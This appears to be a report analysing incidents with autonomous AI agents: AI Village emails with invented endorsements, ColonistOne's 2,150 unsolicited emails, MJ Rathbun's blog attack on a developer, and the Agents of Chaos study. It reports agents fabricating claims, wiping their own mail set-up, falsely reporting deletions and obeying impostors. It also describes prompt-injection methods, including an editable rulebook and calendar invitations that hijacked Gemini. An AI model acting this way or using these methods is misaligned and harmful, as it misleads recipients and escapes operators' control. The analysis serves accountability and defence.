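The table does not reliably show that newer models organise events faster or attract fewer people. In 2025 the agents spent most of their time looking for a venue, whereas in 2026 an experienced organiser offered them two on the first day and signed for one. The older agents might have done as well with the same help. They also had less extra working time than the dates suggest, since two hours on each of 24 weekdays comes to 48 hours, only a third more than in 2026, although the longer calendar did give venues more time to answer.

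Attendance depends on public interest, which may have little to do with how capable the agents are. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that the Village agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and only $510 a year later with much more capable models. She attributes the drop mainly to the public's waning excitement, as viewers could no longer join in the chat and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. Both explanations could apply to the 2026 event, though its 70 sign-ups suggest some interest.

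The newer models had a real budget, which someone else managed, so the absence of another imaginary budget also does not show that they are less prone to inventing one. To separate the effect of the models from the effect of the help, AI Digest would have to give old and new agents the same organiser, money and time, ideally over several events.

The failures in 2026 are more informative than the successes because they happened despite the better conditions. Agents still paused at the wrong moment and named an object they couldn't properly see, even though the event had money and an experienced organiser. This shows that a person who controls the contract and the budget can't prevent every failure that guests will notice, though one evening is too little evidence to tell how often newer agents make these two mistakes.

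## Unsolicited email from agents, and finding who answers for it

Unlike the guests at the San Francisco events, people who get an unexpected email from an AI agent haven't chosen to deal with one, and if they object, they first have to find a human to complain to. The difficulty of doing so varied widely in three cases from 2025 and 2026. The AI Village agents signed their emails with the project's web address, so a recipient could find the staff within minutes. The operator of ColonistOne, an agent that sent 2,150 emails to academics and journalists, used his real name, but when a professor complained to him, the agent answered. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on an open-source programmer, stayed hidden for six days and then came forward anonymously.

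### Invented endorsements in the AI Village's emails

Over two weeks in late 2025, four Claude models in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's own review of the episode, that most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

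The emails to charities promoted a tool that Claude Opus 4.1 had built to check whether someone qualifies for benefits. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two agents, and both turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had read and reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Sonnet 4.5 then told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, although another agent, o3, had done that. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

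Gaskell exaggerated a newspaper's interest in a similar way, but Heifer had refused twice in writing. Opus 4.1 had the refusal in its notes, next to Sonnet's claim about validation. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and suggests that they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A charity that received one of these emails could not see the refusals, the notes or the agents' reasoning.

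Sonnet's misreading can't explain the whole pattern. The agents also promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts, and no false report from a colleague had misled them in that case. Most of the Claude models wrote accurate emails at first but drifted into invention after five or ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and player numbers. Its recorded reasoning for the numbers was only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance", which suggests that it was including what promotional emails normally contain, whether or not it had the facts.

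GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky thinks it may be the most reliable agent in the Village. But seven emails are weak evidence, because several of the Claude models also started out truthful.

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the agents had the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank famous programmers. The third was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web.

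In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the Village's public logs. Opus found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code contribution on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Typing the message into Gmail then took about six minutes and several sessions, because the sessions kept ending too early. After sending it, Opus checked that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59 and began looking for a fourth person to thank.

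Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the AI industry's spending and to the damage he thinks it does to the planet and society, and he was angry that its machines then thanked him for striving for simpler software. The email's account of his career was apparently accurate, so better fact-checking wouldn't have helped. Willison makes a similar point about the earlier emails to charities. He says agents will obviously make mistakes, and the real fault was letting them write to strangers without human review.

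Other recipients complained too. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes an AI Village summary that mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, and the programmer Dan Abramov. If "hundreds" is right, it must refer to all the agents together, since Opus's Sent folder held only 59 messages after the one to Pike.

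The email to Pike was easy to trace. It came from an address at agentvillage.org, gave the project's web address and included a notice that the sender was an AI system. But it named no human, and the signature "Claude Opus 4.5" misled some people. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which makes the model but had no part in running the project.

Binksmith, the AI Digest co-founder, replied publicly to Willison's article. He said staff had changed the agents' prompt and messaged them to stop sending unsolicited email. He expected the emails had wasted very little time, but accepted that staff should probably have acted when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty. AI Digest had published its review of those emails in November, so it knew about the invented endorsements for a month before it restricted the agents. It changed the rule only after a famous programmer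 reacted angrily, and a charity worker with the same complaint might have waited longer.

The new rule was still only an instruction, like the one Summer Yue had given her OpenClaw agent. Willison at first thought AI Digest should disable the email accounts instead, then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. An operator could do more by having its mail system hold any message to a new address until a person releases it. The agent might still open another account, but it would have to bypass the hold to do so.

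### ColonistOne and the professor's complaint

Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, runs an AI agent called ColonistOne on a Claude Opus model. In February 2026 he assigned it to market The Colony, a social media platform for AI agents. It had its own email address and GitHub account. It sent 2,150 emails between 1 June and 3 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, which interviewed Parnell by video and the agent by email. About 50 were story pitches to journalists, and nearly all the rest were letters to researchers. Parnell hadn't planned the mailing and called it "rather unexpected".

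Each letter to a researcher asked whether ColonistOne had reinvented a result from that person's field and, if not, what it should read. One letter that fits this description reached Achaz von Hardenberg, an ecologist at the University of Pavia in Italy, in August. According to iXBT Live's *Нейросеть впервые написала промпт человеку* (2026), the sender asked whether his formulas for counting wild animals could help find hidden defects in computer code. The question is sensible because both problems involve estimating how much a search has missed.

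About 60 people replied. Some were angry or told the agent not to write again, while others engaged with it or tried to break it. When one professor took the matter to Parnell directly, ColonistOne emailed the professor to say this was the wrong "escalation strategy". Hindustan Times reports no reply from Parnell to the professor, only his comment that the agent had been "a bit upset" but was generally very polite.

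The agent's reply removed much of the benefit of having a named operator. Someone who writes to the operator wants a decision from the person who can switch the agent off, but this professor got another email from the agent, and possibly no decision. Either Parnell passed the complaint to the agent or the agent had access to the inbox where it arrived. Parnell could have prevented the reply by keeping complaints in a mailbox the agent couldn't open and answering them himself.

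Parnell also had more control over the mailing than "unexpected" suggests. By ColonistOne's own account, it runs only when he starts a session, and he told Hindustan Times that he didn't stop the emails because he wanted to give it creative autonomy. The mailing may have been the agent's idea, but Parnell allowed it to continue for three months.

When Hindustan Times asked why the emails had stopped, ColonistOne answered that its notes contained no decision to stop and that the system had deleted its session logs from that week. The system deletes logs 30 days after a session ends. The agent also said that the system sometimes switches to an older model when the main one refuses a request, and that the older model took about 4% of the logged steps between late July and late September. Without the logs, Parnell may not be able to tell a recipient which model wrote a particular letter or why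 the agent chose that person. He could easily avoid this problem with future letters by saving the logs before the system deletes them.

### Six days without an operator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which includes deciding whether to accept code from strangers. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a minor performance improvement, and he closed the request. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the account responded with a link to a blog post about him. In it, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* recounts that the agent had searched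 his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy to write the post.

The blog post was public and the agent openly identified itself as an AI called MJ Rathbun, but Shambaugh could not tell who ran it. The Decoder reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed responsibility. Shambaugh's third post about the affair, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), still described the agent's owner as unknown. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward in mid-February. By then the attack had been online for six days.

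Shambaugh's fourth post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports what the operator told him. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it went up, and mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. They never explained why they left it running.

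The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. As evidence for the first explanation, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that contained factual hallucinations and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them by hand. The agent's posts also use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement uses curly ones. However,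 the operator is anonymous, has released no activity logs and could have invented the whole account.

These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement about an attack on himself, though he lists the evidence for and against each explanation. They have limited bearing on accountability, because in every version a person wrote the attack, approved it or left an agent running that could publish without review. Shambaugh still doesn't have that person's name. He found clues to the operator's location and demographic but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

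The anonymous statement gave Shambaugh someone to contact. It appeared on the agent's own blog, so whoever wrote it very likely controlled the agent. He asked the operator to shut MJ Rathbun down, and the account became inactive. But without a name, he couldn't hold anyone to an apology or a correction.

MJ Rathbun's separate accounts protected the operator's privacy, but they kept Shambaugh from seeing who was responsible. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

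### What the emails cost, and who paid

Parnell pays about $80 to $100 a month to run ColonistOne. If he paid for four months, June to September, the 2,150 emails cost him 15 to 19 cents each. The first and last emails were only about three months apart, and three months of payments would make that 11 to 14 cents. Both estimates are probably too high, because the same money paid for everything else the agent did.

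Nobody measured how long recipients spent on the emails. The table assumes two minutes each.

| | Total | Per email | Per reply received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parnell's cost, over four months | $320 to $400 | 15 to 19 cents | About $5.30 to $6.70 |
| Recipients' reading time (assumed) | About 72 hours | 2 minutes | About 72 minutes |

If we also assume that a researcher's time is worth $30 an hour, the two minutes spent on each email cost its reader a dollar, at least five times what the email cost Parnell. Many people will have deleted the email after a few seconds or never seen it, which would lower the total. Anyone who wrote a detailed answer spent much longer than two minutes.

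### Whether openness and good questions excuse the mailing

Hindustan Times asked ColonistOne whether it was a spam bot. The agent called this a fair question and left the answer to recipients. In its defence, it noted that in each letter it wrote to one named researcher about their own work, sold nothing and said plainly that it was an AI. It limited itself to 50 emails a day and says it hasn't written again to people who objected.

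Some recipients value such exchanges. According to ColonistOne, dozens of academics answered its questions in detail. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who studies whether AI could be conscious, called an email from a different agent "thoughtful" (Futurism, *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him*).

However, fewer than 3% of the people ColonistOne wrote to replied, and that includes the angry replies. A few of those who didn't reply may have enjoyed the letter, but the agent had no way of knowing. The exchange also mainly benefited ColonistOne, which was asking experts for free advice. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raised a different objection about the agent that wrote to Shevlin. He argued that Claude had in effect been told to play a humble, curious assistant unsure of its own consciousness, and could equally well adopt a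 very different persona. Futurism adds that a person may have prompted the agent to write the email.

A student's letter can take a professor just as long to read as an agent's, but a student who spends 20 minutes on each one has a good reason to write only to people who might answer. At that pace, 2,150 letters would take more than 700 hours. ColonistOne's operator had hardly any reason to be selective, because each extra letter cost him a few cents and took none of his time.

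The limit of 50 emails a day doesn't help someone who hears from many agents. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, got more than 50 messages in a single week from agents on iLands, a platform where users create AI characters with their own goals and assets. Reading them at two minutes each would take over an hour and a half. Each agent might have written to him only once, well within any limit of its own. One of the platform's founders said that the company hadn't expected agents to seek research collaborations, so Parnell isn't the only operator to be surprised by an agent's email.

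Disclosing that an email comes from an AI helps recipients decide whether to read on, but it doesn't guarantee that the email is welcome or honest. The email Pike received was open about its sender and still infuriated him. An agent can also disclose what it is while asking for money. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published a message from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and was under orders never to claim to be human. The philosopher Toby Ord heard from an agent seeking help to finance its continued existence, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*.

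The defence works best when a letter asks the right expert a specific question, as von Hardenberg's may have done. The defence would be stronger if Parnell had read the letters first and sent only the few dozen most promising.

### What the law covers when nothing is for sale

Spam law mostly covers advertising. Under the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, emails whose primary purpose is to promote a commercial product or service must include a postal address and a way to opt out, but senders don't need consent in advance. The email to Pike promoted nothing commercial, so those rules almost certainly didn't apply to it.

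ColonistOne is a less clear case because marketing was its job. In *Introducing ColonistOne*, a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, it called itself The Colony's Chief Marketing Officer. A follow-up, *Reducing coordination costs in AI agent communities*, announced three free tools to help other agents join the platform. The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 restrict "direct marketing" by email, and the country's data protection regulator takes that term to include promoting an organisation's aims as well as selling. If the letters to researchers promoted The Colony, they could count as marketing even though they sold nothing. The pitches to journalists look closer to marketing than the technical questions do. Even if the emails were marketing, the rule requiring prior consent protects individual subscribers, not corporate ones, so it would probably exclude many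 university addresses.

Data protection law applies even when an email isn't selling anything. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a researcher's name and work email address are personal data. Whoever decides why and how to use them, the "controller", needs a lawful reason. A controller who got the address from somewhere other than the researcher must generally say who it is and where it got the address, no later than in its first message. The researcher can object, and if the purpose is direct marketing, the controller has to stop.

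An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be the controller. A regulator would probably hold Parnell responsible because he set the marketing goal and kept starting the sessions, though he might argue that he never decided to write to researchers. European rules are less likely to apply to the AI Village, which an American charity runs, because they cover organisations abroad mainly when those organisations offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour.

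To use any of these rights, a recipient has to know who the controller is. Pike could have written to AI Digest, and the professor did write to Parnell. But for six days, anyone who objected to what MJ Rathbun had published could complain only to the agent itself.

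## A two-week test of agents with their own email accounts

People who received messages from ColonistOne or MJ Rathbun had trouble finding out who was behind them. Agents have a similar problem, since anyone who knows an agent's address can write to it and claim to be a colleague in a hurry, or even its operator. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what six agents did when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks making requests of them, many of which the researchers had no right to make. The agents recognized some crude tricks, but they also gave private emails to people who shouldn't have had them, and one agent wiped its own memory files for a researcher who had only used its operator's name.

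### How the researchers set up the agents

A laboratory at Northeastern University ran the agents on OpenClaw, the program behind Gaskell and MJ Rathbun. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock, and talked to people on Discord. The agents also had ProtonMail accounts. Jarvis was a partial exception because it managed the mailbox of a fictional man called Danny Varga, which was closer to delegated access.

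The laboratory let the agents run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Like the AI Village agents, they relied on notes they kept in text files to remember earlier conversations.

Each agent had a human operator, whom the researchers call its "owner". Chris Wendler ran Ash, and a colleague called Andy ran Doug and Mira. Setting up email took a lot of human help, as Ash couldn't register for an account by itself. Shapira and colleagues add in a revised version of the paper that the instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took days to get right, because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. The agents could schedule their own work but rarely did so unless told to, and people started most of what the agents did. The test therefore reveals more about how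 agents respond to requests than about what they do on their own initiative.

The agents first sent greetings to members of the laboratory. Participants could then chat with them, give them work or try to break them. Shapira and colleagues wrote up eleven cases and five failed attacks. Two of the eleven cases have little to do with authority. In one, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, although Mira's machine had no browser and Doug's first suggestions didn't work on it. In the other, Quinn's answers about a jailed Hong Kong publisher and about research on censorship broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to Moonshot AI's service.

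### Requests from people without authority

Natalie Shapira had no authority over Doug or Mira, but when she asked them to list, create and transfer files on their operator's machine, they did most of what she asked. The agents also worked for people from outside the laboratory whom their operators had never mentioned. They mainly refused requests that looked obviously suspicious. In effect, they judged whether a request seemed harmful without checking whether the person was entitled to make it. Before running commands for a stranger, Doug and Mira should have had some authorization from their operator, Andy, such as a list of people allowed to use the machine.

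Other tests point to the same weakness. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers more than 1,200 rounds of hostile interaction with OpenClaw and five related programs. The agents often treated attempts to explore a system as ordinary troubleshooting.

Ash disclosed the contents of its inbox more gradually. A researcher complained that Ash had lost his emails and then blamed him for the loss. By their next conversation Ash had no memory of this, so the researcher supplied a transcript, and Ash apologised again. When he asked for a list of messages, Ash at first gave him only the four he had sent. He then said that colleagues had written too and that he was running out of time. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, and later the text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

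Ash accepted a grievance and a deadline as a good enough reason to open the whole inbox. The researcher had sent a test email during the first conversation, which was fair evidence that he controlled the address it came from, so it was reasonable to show him his own four messages. But Ash needed Wendler's permission to show him anyone else's.

To test Jarvis, the researchers planted a fictional social security number and bank account number in Danny's mailbox. A researcher other than Danny introduced himself to Jarvis, described an invented project, mentioned Danny by name and said the matter was urgent. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number. When the researcher asked for the full emails instead, Jarvis provided them, including both numbers.

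Jarvis had also refused to email some of this information, including the social security number, while the researchers were planting it, so they sent it by hand. It seems to have reacted to how sensitive a request sounded, since it refused to send the number for its operator but then gave it to a stranger who hadn't used the words "social security number". Knowing Danny's name didn't show that the stranger was allowed to read his mail, because anyone who had dealt with him would know it. Jarvis needed that permission from Danny himself.

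Doug was more cautious when a researcher asked it to organise a meeting with Andy. It treated the request as suspicious, refused and sent a follow-up email to justify the refusal, but in the process it gave out Andy's private email address. Doug could have passed the request on without proof of who was asking, because Andy was free to decline. Giving out the address needed Andy's permission, because he can't take it back and anyone who has it can write to him without going through Doug.

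### An impostor in a new conversation

Several researchers failed a number of times before they managed to pass for an agent's operator. One of them made Ash suspicious by asking for information about other users, then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent number hadn't changed, and refused.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation in which it had become suspicious. It judged the sender's identity by the display name and the tone of the messages. As instructed, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people, and the researcher was able to rename it and reassign administrative access.

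Ash had checked the account number in the first channel, but in the second it had nothing to compare the number with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the operator's number into the agent's standing instructions. They call this a partial remedy because it works only on Discord, and other services may not offer a stable identifier. When ordered to delete everything, Ash should also have asked Wendler to confirm through a channel he had set up beforehand.

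*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns more generally that these agents judge trust partly by the labels on a message, such as the sender's name or role, which an attacker can manipulate. Somebody else may also reuse approvals that an agent has stored from earlier exchanges. The survey suggests credentials that expire quickly or work only once. Wendler could approve a deletion with such a code, and nobody who found it in the chat the next day could use it.

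After the two weeks ended, Shapira used the same method to pose as Wendler. She invented an emergency, accused a named man of planning serious harm and ordered Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and other people too. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account there had been temporarily suspended. According to the dates on the published logs, the method still worked nine days after the first successful impersonation.

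Recipients of the warning would have had a hard time spotting the fraud. The impostor had deceived Ash, which then sent the warning under its own name and from its own account, so the usual checks on an email's domain would not have flagged it. Several participants knew Shapira and asked her about the message within minutes, but a stranger on the contact list would probably have replied to Ash.

### The secret and the lost mail program

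Ash's best-known failure began when Shapira asked it to keep a secret, a fictional password that she sent by email. Ash agreed, but then said on a public Discord channel that it would reply only by email, which revealed that there was a secret. Shapira asked it to delete the message.

Ash had no tool for deleting emails. As Shapira kept pressing, it looked for other ways and proposed resetting the entire email account on its machine, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its mail set-up and could not use its email until Wendler reinstalled everything by hand.

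Shapira's request was good evidence of what she wanted, but only Wendler could decide to give up the email program, which belonged to his system. Ash seems to have recognised that the step was drastic, since it asked twice, but it asked Shapira, who wanted the deletion, rather than Wendler. It could also have suggested that she change her password, which would have made the email harmless.

The reset didn't delete the secret. Ash reported that it had, but when Wendler opened the mailbox on Proton's website, the email was still there. Ash had removed only the program on its own machine that fetched the mail. (The first version of the paper sometimes calls this destroying the mail server, and the revised version corrects it to the local mail program.) Checking the mailbox itself would have shown that the email had not been deleted.

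The next day, at Wendler's request, Ash posted about the episode on Moltbook, presenting it as proof that Ash would refuse harmful requests even from people in authority. Another agent, unconnected to the laboratory, put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

### Promises and reports that turned out false

Ash also published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained, and Ash offered to remove his name. Alex rejected this and each later offer as too little. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed him what it had changed and finally agreed to leave the Discord server. It also offered to delete its memory file altogether, but then refused.

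Alex's complaint was genuine and entitled him to have his own name taken down, but not to decide what happened to Ash's other records or whether Ash stayed on the server. Those decisions were Wendler's, and he ended the dispute with one message telling Ash that the server was Ash's own. Ash immediately replied that it would stay.

Several things Ash had told Alex were untrue or impossible. It said the record was gone, but the names were still in its current conversation, and a second researcher noticed the contradiction. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who spoke. It also promised to leave a server, though only an administrator could remove it. Someone outside the laboratory might have relied on any of these statements, especially the one about deleting personal data.

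An agent's report can be accurate but omit something its operator needs to know. A researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file, and Ash started two programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing this for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that it would waste resources, but left the two programs running. Doug and Mira each agreed to keep a record of all their conversations with Shapira, and the files grew with every message. She then sent more than ten emails with large attachments, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The agents hadn't told Andy that they were using more and more of his storage.

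### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

A researcher, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but Negev could still edit the document. He later added a list of banned members and special days on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira, and emailed Flux to try to persuade it to shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked, so that they might follow the same rules.

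This is a form of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Ash accepted the rules as legitimate because the document was in its own memory. Ash needed a copy that Wendler had approved and that nobody else could change.

Shapira and colleagues now report that Ash refused to act on the planted instructions about half the time, which makes it less obedient than the first version of the paper suggested. When it refused, Negev reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. An agent that explains its refusals helps an attacker a good deal if the attacker can keep trying without penalty.

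### The attacks that failed

In some of the failed attacks, a researcher tried to get an agent to spread harmful instructions to other agents, disguising them as encoded text, a picture, system settings or administrator commands. The agent decoded the hidden text, recognised its purpose and refused, and it kept refusing through more than 14 variations of the fake commands. Ash also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, although Shapira presented this as a harmless challenge and used her own address as the example.

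Jarvis refused to alter an email that it had already shown to the wrong person. The researcher claimed that a bank account number in the email was wrong and pointed out that Jarvis could access the stored mail directly. Jarvis replied that it would handle email only through the proper interface.

Another researcher, Gabriele, emailed Doug and Mira from his personal address and claimed to be Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's usual email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe him and asked Andy on Discord, who confirmed that it was still him. Shapira and colleagues call this check circular, because an impostor who controlled the Discord account would have said the same. They also note that the two agents' agreement added nothing, since both relied on that account.

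The refusal was sound, because an unknown address shouldn't outweigh an account the agents had dealt with all along. Doug also reasonably objected that Gabriele controlled every proof he offered. But if Andy really had lost his accounts, he couldn't have regained control through the agents. They needed a contact agreed in advance that didn't depend on either account, such as a second person in the laboratory.

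In the remaining case, Doug refused Shapira's request to move a file, but Mira complied. When they discussed it, Doug warned Mira that Shapira was probing them both, and Mira promised to stop complying. Shapira and colleagues later found no record of this new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have forgotten it by the next conversation.

### What two weeks of probing can establish

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and didn't try to measure how often they do. They recorded only some of the failed attempts, and they repeated or reworded some attacks until one worked, so dividing successes by attempts wouldn't give a meaningful success rate.

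The cases don't show which model is safer either. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, appears in seven of the eleven cases, partly because many researchers chose to test it. Nobody tried the successful impersonation on Doug or Mira, which both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, as part of a matched comparison. Those two agents also did a lot of work for people who weren't their operators.

The revised paper also corrects the length of a pointless conversation that Ash and Flux kept going after a researcher told each to answer the other. The first version reported at least nine days, but the conversation lasted about an hour and the agents ended it themselves. The correction removes much of the evidence that agents get stuck in runaway conversations, but it does not affect the identity cases.

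The most serious objection to the study is that some of the damage reflects an unusually permissive set-up. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which is that its agents aren't meant to serve several users and that operators shouldn't give untrusted people direct access to channels such as Discord. The laboratory also removed limits on commands that OpenClaw applies by default.

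An agent with its own email address can't follow that advice completely if its job is to deal with the public. Gaskell had to read replies from sponsors and journalists its operators had never met. An operator can still block such an agent's access to files and commands it doesn't need. With those limits, Ash could not have wiped its mail program, but Jarvis could still have forwarded Danny's emails because its job was to read and send mail.

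### Authority and blame

Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a clear representation of whom an agent serves, whom else its actions affect and what it owes to each. The agents' instructions named an operator but gave them no reliable way to verify who was speaking. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, most recent or most forceful.

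The researchers regard prompt injection as part of a language model's design, because the model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text. They doubt that adding authentication will fix it, and they count the impersonation of Wendler as an example. That case looks more fixable than they suggest, because the software around the model could block deletions unless the requester's account number was Wendler's, regardless of the model's output. This check wouldn't have helped in the case of the constitution, where the agent was acting on a document in its own memory.

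The researchers describe another gap, between what the agents understood and what they could do, using a six-level scale of autonomy from Reuth Mirsky, a co-author. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it can also recognize when a situation exceeds its abilities and hand over to a person. The researchers place the agents' understanding at level 2, although the agents could take level 4 actions such as installing software and rewriting their own settings.

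Shapira and colleagues consider who was to blame for the loss of Ash's mail program. Shapira asked for the reset, Ash carried it out, and Wendler hadn't set up access controls. OpenClaw's developers and the company that trained the model might also share the blame. The researchers leave the question open, but ask that builders and operators at least state what human oversight exists and what it can't be expected to catch.

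The revised version weakens the case against OpenClaw's developers because it shows that the laboratory chose to give the agents unrestricted access. Wendler was also the only person with both the authority to limit what Ash could do for strangers and the means to repair the damage. That is a good reason to hold the operator responsible first, even if somebody else deserves part of the blame.

### Later tests with newer models

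*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) adds the controls that case studies like these lack. Its framework, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds publicly reported incidents and runs five current models through each one several times, alongside a matched control version without the suspected cause. In one rebuilt incident, models wiped records from a live database in about half the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions.

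For all five models, incidents with no attacker caused more harm than those involving prompt injection. Defences that look for planted instructions are little help when there is no attacker to plant them. When the software required the user's confirmation or tracked where data was going, none of the models caused harm. For an agent that takes requests from strangers, the confirmation would have to come from the operator. Ash asked for confirmation before it wiped its mail program, but the confirmation came from Shapira, who was not its operator.

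## Invitations that agents receive: hidden instructions and automatic acceptance

A calendar invitation can put text in front of an agent without any conversation, whereas the researchers who misled Ash had to talk to it, and some needed several attempts. Anyone who knows the calendar owner's email address can send an invitation, many calendars display it before the owner answers, and an agent that looks up the day's events reads whatever the sender wrote. In 2025 and early 2026, security researchers used invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant open the windows in a user's home and leak details of private meetings, and to make ChatGPT search a mailbox. Invitations sent in good faith can also cause trouble if an agent accepts a meeting that nobody wants to attend.

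### Why strangers can write in a calendar

Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings for adding invitations to a calendar. Under "From everyone", every invitation sent directly to the owner's address goes straight onto the calendar. Under "Only if the sender is known", an invitation does so only if the sender is in the owner's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has dealt with the owner before. Under the strictest setting, an event appears only after the owner responds to the email. Google added the known-senders option in July 2022 to reduce spam (*Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*, 2022).

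The stricter settings can make people miss meetings they want. The scheduling company Calendly explains in *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* that, by default, an unknown sender's event stays off the calendar until the recipient confirms knowing the sender and accepts the invitation. It then explains how to switch to "From everyone". A business that books meetings with new customers has a good reason to choose this setting, even though it is the least protective.

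Scammers already use calendar invitations to target people. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports that email-security companies have seen a sharp rise in malicious invitations. One of them, Sublime Security, counted about 13 times as many calendar-based attacks in August 2026 as in July, though ConsumerAffairs' *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way* cautions that this figure covers only what Sublime observed. An event can stay on the calendar even when a security system catches the invitation email, so an agent may read text that the company's mail filter has already flagged as dangerous.

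### How an event becomes an instruction

When a user asks an agent about today's meetings, its software puts the events' text into the same context as the operator's instructions. A stranger can therefore attempt prompt injection by writing instructions into an event, much as a researcher did by editing the rulebook that Ash followed.

In *Calendar Invite Prompt Injection Defense*, a guide for Nylas, Geene writes that a hidden instruction can be in an event's title, description, location or even an attendee's name. An email attack depends on the agent opening a particular message, whereas the agent sees a calendar event every time it checks that day. Geene applies Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent is in danger when it has private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An agent that can read a calendar and answer invitations usually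 has all three.

### The Gemini study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of the tests, they sent an invitation with instructions in its title. The instructions had no effect until the person playing the victim asked about upcoming events.

Gemini had a central model that directed specialised agents for the calendar, home appliances and other services. These agents could not start one another, which should have prevented an attacker from using a calendar event to operate a window. But the calendar agent included the event's title, which contained the planted instructions, in its answer to the central model. When the victim then said "thanks", the central model started the home appliance agent.

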